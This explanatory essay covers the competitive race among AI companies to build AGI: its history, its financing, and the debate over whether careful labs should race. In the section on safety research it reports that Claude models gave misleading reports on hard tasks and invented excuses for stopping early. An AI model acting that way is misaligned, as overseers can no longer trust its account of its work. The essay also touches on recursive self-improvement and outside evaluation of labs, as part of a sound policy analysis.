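# The race to AGI as a reason for AI companies to scale fast

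## What is the race to AGI, and who is in it?

The race to AGI is the competition among a few companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The main competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. A company races when it develops AI faster than it would if no rival could overtake it.

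Company leaders cite this competition as their reason for raising very large sums, selling widely and building data centres quickly. They argue that a slower company would lose its influence over how AGI turns out. Critics, including some of the companies' own employees, reply that moving this fast makes the technology more dangerous.

### What AGI means

The best-known definition comes from the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The idea is older. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cites a definition from 1997, in writing on international security, which described machines that could take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. Around 2007 the researcher Ben Goertzel used the phrase to set such machines apart from "narrow" AI, which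 does one kind of task, such as playing chess, as Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?*

People disagree about whether AGI exists yet largely because they are measuring different things. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* distinguishes breadth from skill, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were clumsy but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes breadth and so thinks AGI arrived with those early language models. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, wants a machine that learns from far less material than today's models, which take in much of the internet. OpenAI instead defines AGI by whether AI could do paid work better than people. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists that economic test among the disputed criteria, along with whether AGI needs a body.

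The campaign site Keep the Future Human argues that even "human level" is a poor measure, because people differ so much at any given kind of work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried to avoid this problem by using a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains.

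The definition of AGI has also mattered financially. OpenAI's contract with its backer Microsoft once attached consequences to reaching AGI, and leaked documents reportedly put the threshold at $100 billion in earnings. That provision was gone by September 2026, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The companies kept raising money and training stronger models after the announcement, and some of their researchers now describe the goal as superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. A rough definition is enough for judging what the companies do, because their argument requires only AI so capable that whoever builds it gains unusual power or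 can do unusual harm.

### What it takes to build it

A modern AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, computers feed the model huge amounts of text and other material and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve its output. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems or giving answers that people prefer. The company then runs the finished model for its customers, a process called inference.

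All of this takes compute: chips, data centres and electricity. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers and half to research and training. Chips that are serving customers can't be used to train the next model at the same time, but customers' payments help to rent more chips.

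Stronger models have come from more compute and from better methods. With more compute, a company can train a larger model on more data, or let it practise on problems for longer. Better methods (a new model design, cleaner data, a better training procedure) produce a stronger model with the same compute. The two are hard to separate because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used more of its research compute for experiments than for final training runs.

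Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest developers planning computing infrastructure that would cost far more than their current profits, and possibly more than they can raise by themselves. The companies have responded with commercial scaling, which means raising capital, selling products and building compute quickly to train stronger models.

### Three contests under one name

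When people in the industry talk about "the race", they may mean any of three competitions.

The prize in the race to build AGI first is power over the technology itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, was referring to this race when he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Winning this race matters only if a lead of some months gives the winner a lasting advantage.

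Competing for customers and capital is ordinary business, and several companies can do well at it at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very fast, reaching a combined $105 billion in annualised revenue by August 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that customer demand exceeded what the whole industry's chips could supply. It also reported that investors had become less keen on OpenAI's shares after the company spent heavily on compute, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline.

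The contest between the United States and China is about national power, and governments take part in it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in September 2026, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." It is less clear whether Chinese companies see themselves in the same contest. According to a June commentary in Fortune (2026), tighter capital and fewer advanced chips push them towards low prices, quick applications and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading US companies keep pursuing AGI.

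One product can count in all three contests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not expected that from a Chinese company for at least another six months, and that American firms were already using cheap Chinese models. This overlap makes the senses of "race" easy to confuse, but a reason that holds in one contest may fail in another. A company that loses customers to a rival has suffered a commercial loss. Whether it has also lost influence over AGI depends on how much sales help a company stay at the frontier, which has to be shown separately.

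### The contestants in December 2026

A frontier company is one that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Membership shifts, but these are the main ones and their sources of money:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and relies on sales and outside investors. It was seeking up to $20 billion more at the start of December and had moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*.
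- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also lives on sales and investors, and since 19 November 2026 the investors include the public. Its listing raised a record $81.3 billion, by the figure in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.
- Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which pays for it out of a very profitable advertising and cloud business.
- Meta funds its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, mainly from advertising on Facebook and Instagram.
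- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes.
- In China, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance among the most notable developers. Alibaba and ByteDance have large businesses of their own to draw on, Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and Moonshot depends on outside investors. DeepSeek took in nearly $16 billion in a single funding round from technology companies and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

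Google and Meta can pay for research out of other income, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep persuading customers and shareholders to pay for theirs. The argument for rapid commercial growth therefore applies mostly to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Lack of money also limits the Chinese companies. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying in November, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

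The contestants also do business with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers, including Google. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is ahead, because a company may not have released its best model. Days after launching Astra, OpenAI disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

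### Why a small lead might grow

Part of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, with people doing less and less of the work. Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

A simple example shows why this worries people who are behind. Suppose a company's models double in some measure of ability every twelve months, and a rival follows exactly the same path three months later. The leader's models are then about 19 percent ahead. Now suppose AI research assistants cut the doubling time to one month for both companies. The rival is still three months behind, but that is now three doublings, so the leader's models are eight times as able. To extend its lead in time as well, the leader would need something extra, such as more chips or a powerful model that it uses for its own research and does not share. If the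 rival can copy the leader's methods, the lead shrinks. The doubling time also may not fall that far, since experiments still take chips and time however clever the researcher is.

The early part of the cycle is already under way. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That figure measures usage, and research itself may be speeding up by much less. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that the company uses its AI to develop the next models faster. Asked whether AI was designing its successors without human supervision, he answered "absolutely not", according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026).

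### The argument for speed

The companies' justification comes down to four steps.

1. AGI is coming whoever builds it. Several companies in at least two countries have the knowledge and the money, so if one stops, the others carry on.
2. It matters who builds it. A careful builder would test for dangers and share the benefits, and a careless or power-hungry one might do neither. OpenAI pledged in its Charter to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and not to help concentrate power.
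3. Only those at the frontier have influence. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.
4. Staying at the frontier takes rapid commercial growth. The Charter already anticipated a need for "substantial resources". In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, gave the need "to raise more capital" as a particular reason for the company's new legal structure.

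The conclusion depends on all four steps. Someone might agree that AGI is near and that who builds it matters a great deal, and still think that a company could influence the outcome from slightly behind the frontier, or reach the frontier with fewer products and less money. The first step is also partly the companies' own doing, because each can cite its rivals' speed as proof that AGI will arrive regardless of what it does, and they can cite its speed in the same way.

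The counterargument is that racing makes an accident more likely. OpenAI warned in the same Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

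## How did companies founded to make AI safe come to compete on speed?

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Five years later, a group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic, hoping to give safety more weight. Each time, people who worried about a race added a competitor to it. Lawsuits have since made public many of the private emails about these decisions, so readers can now compare them with the founders' public statements.

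### "Someone other than Google"

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, and sold it to Google in 2014. According to press reports at the time, they took the dangers of AI seriously enough to ask for an ethics board as part of the deal. The sale also ended their money worries. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, later estimated in an email that DeepMind cost about $250 million to run in 2016, not counting compute, when its parent company earned about $20 billion. The email is in Habryka's *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* (2024), which compiles the OpenAI founders' correspondence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

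Musk did not like Google owning the leading laboratory. He has said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously when they argued about it as friends. The New York Times reported that during one argument, at a party, Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital minds.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email contains the first two steps of the argument the companies later made, that AGI is coming anyway and that it matters who builds it. Altman was also looking for a backer, and Musk already feared Google.

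OpenAI's public announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), did not mention Google. It described a non-profit laboratory that had no need to earn a financial return, would encourage its researchers to publish, and would share its patents. Funders had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

Google's spending strongly influenced that figure. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Most of the money never arrived. OpenAI says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).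 By February 2016 Altman was asking Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an exhibit on the site Tech Emails.

Rivalry affected pay even sooner. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and asked Musk whether OpenAI could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the next day. Two months later, Brockman asked how high to bid for researchers, and Musk told him to go higher or they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

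OpenAI's founders were also less committed to openness than the company's name suggested. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer. He thought sharing everything was right for now, if only because it helped with recruitment.

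### Compute, money and control

OpenAI's need for money grew in 2017. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that several projects kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power. OpenAI therefore sought much more compute than it had planned to use. Its researchers believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and so have influence over AGI.

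Pachocki was writing nine years later, but an email from July 2017 supports the account. In it Sutskever argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of experiments that take longer, so the speed of their computers limits how large a model they can usefully try. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics processors and that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000. Catching up would take a lot of capital.

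This reasoning combines a technical argument, that AGI needs fast computers, with a competitive one, that Google would not wait. Only the second was a reason to hurry, because Sutskever also expected hardware to become ten times faster every year. On that very optimistic forecast, a laboratory with no competitors could have waited two years and had machines a hundred times faster.

That summer the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but they disagreed over who would run it. Musk wanted clear control at the start, which he said would soon dilute as the board grew, and Brockman understood him to want 50 to 60 percent of the shares. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to prevent "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to design a company in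 which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes after they wrote.

OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being, and the founders disagreed about how much it could raise that way. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between them, noted that Brockman and Sutskever thought a serious effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. He also mentioned a possible further gift of perhaps $100 million if OpenAI remained a non-profit, though nobody had firmly committed to it.

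By January 2018 Musk was writing that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Everyone in the correspondence agreed that something had to change, but they wanted very different things:

- Altman's team had looked at selling a cryptocurrency to the public, and dropped the idea after its safety researchers raised concerns and Musk refused to support it.
- Karpathy, who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for research out of car sales. Musk called this the only path with any hope of matching Google.
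- Brockman wanted a major expansion of OpenAI itself.

Karpathy had also considered the for-profit route. He worried that building a product would distract from research, and that investors might push the company in the wrong directions. Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

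### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter two months after Musk's departure. Besides warning about a race, OpenAI also promised in it that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

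The promise is weaker than it first looks because it covers only the late stage of development, and OpenAI decides whether a rival is close to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. Two companies that distrust each other's safety work could both make this promise and keep racing. Still, it could have cost investors money, and OpenAI repeated it when it was seeking investment.

In March 2019, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Board members with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also told investors that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if the investors got nothing.

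Altman had sent Musk a draft of this announcement five days earlier, and the two versions give different reasons for the change. In the draft, OpenAI had "needed to scale much faster" than planned because investment in compute across the field was growing exponentially, and it had not been able to raise enough as a non-profit. In the published text, OpenAI had "decided to scale much faster" because it had seen in its own research that the most impressive systems used the most computing power. The emails do not explain the edit, and both reasons may have been true.

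OpenAI said it would concentrate on new AI technology rather than commercial products. The draft had allowed for licensing income and the final version did not, but within four months OpenAI was planning to license. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2019) said that the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some technology short of AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing was meant to fund building AGI. In October, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

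Microsoft also feared falling behind Google. Five weeks before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admitted that he had once dismissed the AI laboratories' game-playing projects as stunts, but had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one Google language model, BERT-large, even with Google's design to copy. Google was already using such models to improve its search engine and Gmail. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain "why I want us to do this".

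In the part of his email that the court released, Scott wrote about search results, email software and being years behind in scale. Microsoft was trying to keep up with Google's products, while OpenAI was taking Microsoft's money to compete over AGI.

### The model Anthropic did not release

In 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, began discussing with colleagues whether to leave. He resigned late that year with six other senior staff, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile by Perrigo, cites one person who spoke with Amodei at the time and said Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei has said only that his co-founders trusted one another and shared the same values.

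Amodei explained the ideas behind the split more fully to Fortune in 2023. The group believed that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, but that scale alone would not give them good values, so safety needed work of its own. These beliefs create a conflict for a company. If the important dangers appear in the largest models, people who want to study them have to build or borrow those models, and being careful does not lower the cost. Anthropic had no plan for covering that cost. Amodei later told Fortune that the founders had not known how or when the company would make money.

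In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, with about 50 employees, finished training its chatbot, Claude. Amodei decided to keep it for internal safety testing. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that the company had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and lose the time needed to build such systems safely, as NDTV reported. His account favors Anthropic and came years after the decision, but the company's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* supports it. Anthropic wrote there that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it had used the first Claude for safety research before offering it to the public.

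According to a 2026 Inside Retail report citing four people familiar with the matter, Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told staff to hurry out a competing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November 2022. The New York Times also reported within months of the launch that OpenAI released it mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, according to Willison in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. If this is right, rumours of a model that Anthropic had held back to avoid starting a race helped to start one.

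Before ChatGPT's release, some OpenAI employees thought that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might bore people, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Two months after the release, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users.

### Google's "code red"

Google already had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, LaMDA, which it had offered to a small number of people. In December 2022 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and moved teams from across the company onto AI products, as 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reported. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned for strategy meetings.

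*Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald, describes an internal slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023 and a version of Google's search engine with a chatbot. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for the search chatbot. It set a lower bar for other products, for which it would try to reduce problems such as hate speech and misinformation but did not expect to prevent them.

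Google had a search business worth $149 billion to protect, so it had reason to hurry whether or not anyone there believed in AGI. The same was true of Microsoft, which put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023 and soon had to deal publicly with the chatbot's bizarre behaviour. Ordinary competition for customers had sped up the companies that were also trying to build AGI. In December 2025, Altman in turn declared a code red of his own because of the progress of Google's Gemini models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

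### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month it published *Core Views on AI Safety*. The essay argues that some safety problems appear only in models near the frontier, so a safety company needs to work with them. It also warns that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI.

In April TechCrunch reported on a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and expected to spend about $1 billion on it over 18 months. It told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

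That forecast looks doubtful now, because several companies are still close to the front. In 2023 it turned the race from a danger into a reason to invest. Anthropic's leaders could have believed that the race was frightening and also that they needed money urgently, since both would follow if an early lead became permanent. But any rival could have made the same argument to its own investors, and the more rivals believed it, the faster every company would have to go.

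In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei looked back on Anthropic's course as a middle way between not building AI and building it too fast. In his view, the first would deny people AI's benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and the second would be reckless. The company therefore tried to succeed commercially and make rivals compete on safety (the "race to the top").

### The cap comes off

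In early 2023, OpenAI still cited its capped-profit structure as a protection. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome, including the cap on shareholders' returns and the Charter's promise to assist other projects instead of racing them.

By December 2024 OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure. In a post titled *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. It said it would again need more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing money on that scale wanted ordinary shares. The reasoning was the same as in the 2019 draft, but now it was public and the sums were larger.

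OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the non-profit's control. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) opposed the plan in an open letter, arguing that competitive advantage was not a sufficient justification and that OpenAI had not explained why the non-profit had to give up control. Not For Private Gain wrote that the founders had chosen a non-profit because they thought the public would suffer if a company developed AGI for private profit. On this view, OpenAI's duty is to its mission, even if fulfilling that duty weakens its competitive position.

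OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' returns in May 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement it announced on 28 October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation and has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation now holds ordinary shares, which gain or lose value in proportion with everyone else's. If AGI turns out to be extremely profitable, investors will get a proportionate share of the excess, nearly all of which would have gone to the non-profit under the cap.

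Musk had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman "stole a charity". The case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026 and ended on 18 May. After about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk, who had given $38 million in OpenAI's early years, had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not reach the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so the trial did not settle whether the founders broke their promises or misused Musk's donations. By then Musk was running a competitor, xAI.

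### Did the race cause these choices?

Private records make it hard to dismiss the race as a story companies told the public. Altman raised salaries because of DeepMind's offers. Weeks before Microsoft invested, its executives discussed their fear of Google in an email they had no reason to expect outsiders to read. The timing of ChatGPT's release is further evidence, if the four anonymous sources are right. In each case, someone learned what a rival was doing and then acted, often within days.

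Rivalry explains the changes of ownership and control less well. The founders all feared Google, but they proposed different structures in response: a non-profit, a merger with Tesla, a company under Musk's control and a capped-profit partnership. Ambition and money helped to decide between these, as Sutskever and Brockman admitted of themselves in 2017. OpenAI could have remained a non-profit funded by perhaps a few hundred million dollars in donations, though Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had seen "no alternative to a structure change" given the capital OpenAI needed. A non-profit with that funding could not have matched Google, so whether it was a real alternative depends on whether OpenAI had to match Google to do any good.

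OpenAI has also changed its explanations but not its behaviour. In April 2026, Altman (2026) acknowledged in *Our principles* that buying huge amounts of compute on a relatively small revenue looked odd. He attributed it to a belief in "universal prosperity", without mentioning rivals. The new principles also contain no promise to stop and assist another project, though Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other AGI developers on safety problems before going further. Five months later, Pachocki gave the older reason, writing that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. In the same passage, he said he did not mean that greatly accelerating this research was the right collective choice for the field.

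Pachocki's statement is the better evidence that the race drives decisions, because he was defending a course he would not recommend to the whole field. This doesn't mean the companies had no choice. Amodei feared the same race in 2022 and held back Claude's release. The race started anyway, and Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In 2024, Amodei said he suspected the decision had been right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

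## Does a careful company do more good by racing than by staying out?

Anthropic is the best-known case of a company that joined the race because it was worried about the race. People who defend that choice usually rely on an argument from presence at the frontier. It shares its first premise with the companies' case for speed and has four in all:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not the careful company takes part.
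2. A careful builder lowers the total risk.
3. Safety research needs the strongest models.
4. Governments and rivals listen to leading companies more than to outsiders.

The argument's four premises don't imply its conclusion that a careful company does more good at the frontier than it would by staying out. They cover what the company can gain by taking part but omit the harm it may do by adding another competitor. The argument also needs a premise that the gain is larger than the harm.

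Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence of the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. He argues that the risks of AI depend on how developers build and manage it. The risk that a criminal could use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer built and tested. The risk that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei adds that carefully built AI is likely to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI.

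### Does safety research need the strongest models?

Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He said that slowing down then to work on their alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

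If Amodei's later account is right, researchers could learn little about serious safety problems from the models of 2023, which weakens the case Anthropic made that year for working with frontier models. The defence then has to be that Anthropic needed to start early to be at the frontier now. That depends on how hard it is to catch up later.

Researchers can also study strong models without building them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what an outside researcher found while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for work. On very hard tasks, the models' reports were often extremely misleading, and the models sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early.

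Outsiders normally can't watch a model in training or test one that the company has not released. But a company can give outsiders access, as Anthropic began to do in 2026. So the third premise supports a weaker conclusion than its defenders want. It is a reason to want at least one frontier company that gives safety researchers access, but not a reason for everyone who cares about safety to start a frontier company.

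Safety research is another reason to want the strongest models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. This research would take a lot of compute and access to the strongest models, and a frontier company has both.

### How the race to the top is supposed to work

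Amodei defends the fourth premise with the "race to the top" argument, and his November essay gives the most concrete description of it so far. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly out of sight.

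Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that a company sets an example and something like market pressure spreads it, not that the company hurries to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He acknowledges "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can still have this effect, but less strongly.

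The denial is hard to reconcile with what some of his own staff have said. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported. Amodei himself writes in his essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic may well want to set an example, which does not require the fastest possible progress, but it also seems to want to reach AGI before certain others do, and these aims can conflict.

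Amodei offers his own experience as evidence for the recruiting effect, but he doesn't name a practice or a company that adopted it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. He thinks the results are usually good despite this.

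### Who copied whom?

The safety framework is the clearest example of a practice that has spread. It is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic published the first from a frontier company in September 2023, drawing on ideas from METR. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025.

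Some early copies of Anthropic's first framework were weaker than the original, but OpenAI's was stricter about how often to test. Anthropic's called for dangerous-capability tests each time the effective compute behind a model grew fourfold. OpenAI's called for them at every doubling, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Google DeepMind's framework was also vaguer about what the company would do when a model crossed a threshold, and xAI's was a draft for future models. Companies have since weakened some of these rules.

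The timing fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked the leading companies to set out theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic probably made it easier for officials to ask for this, since they could point to a company that already had a framework. Meta and xAI published just as the deadline arrived, so their promise to governments explains their frameworks better than pressure from recruits does.

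A more recent test is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with roughly an employee's access, so that they can see models in training and speak to staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to the practice in his September essay, and the consulting firm Accenture signed on within a week. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said METR had started work. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

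Rivals have so far matched this only in part. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor who never sees a model in training. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. In September, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic, so he was again not relying on rivals to imitate it voluntarily.

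A copy would have the same weaknesses as the original. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it, and no settled way of paying them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

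METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first big report from inside the company, supports part of this criticism. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, and it means the race limits how much a company can show the public even when it invites inspectors in. METR was allowed, though, to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

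Both practices require fairly little of a company. Publishing a framework takes staff time, and Anthropic kept control over what METR could reveal. Holding back the first Claude in 2022 was a much larger sacrifice, and OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT. Restraint may help a company recruit, but a rival can gain more by taking the customers. The race to the top has therefore worked best for practices that don't slow development.

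### What an entrant has to make up for

A worked example shows how much good influence a newcomer needs. The numbers are invented because Amodei does not estimate how much leading companies speed up the field, though he concedes that they do.

Suppose four companies are building AGI, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. A fifth company then joins, and the extra competition brings AGI forward by six months. If each lost month of preparation raises every company's risk by a fiftieth, losing six months raises it from 5 percent to 5.6 percent.

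Suppose the newcomer is perfectly safe but nobody copies it. The other four now have a combined 20.7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the newcomer has made the world more dangerous without having an accident of its own. In this example, it can reduce the overall risk only by changing what the others do.

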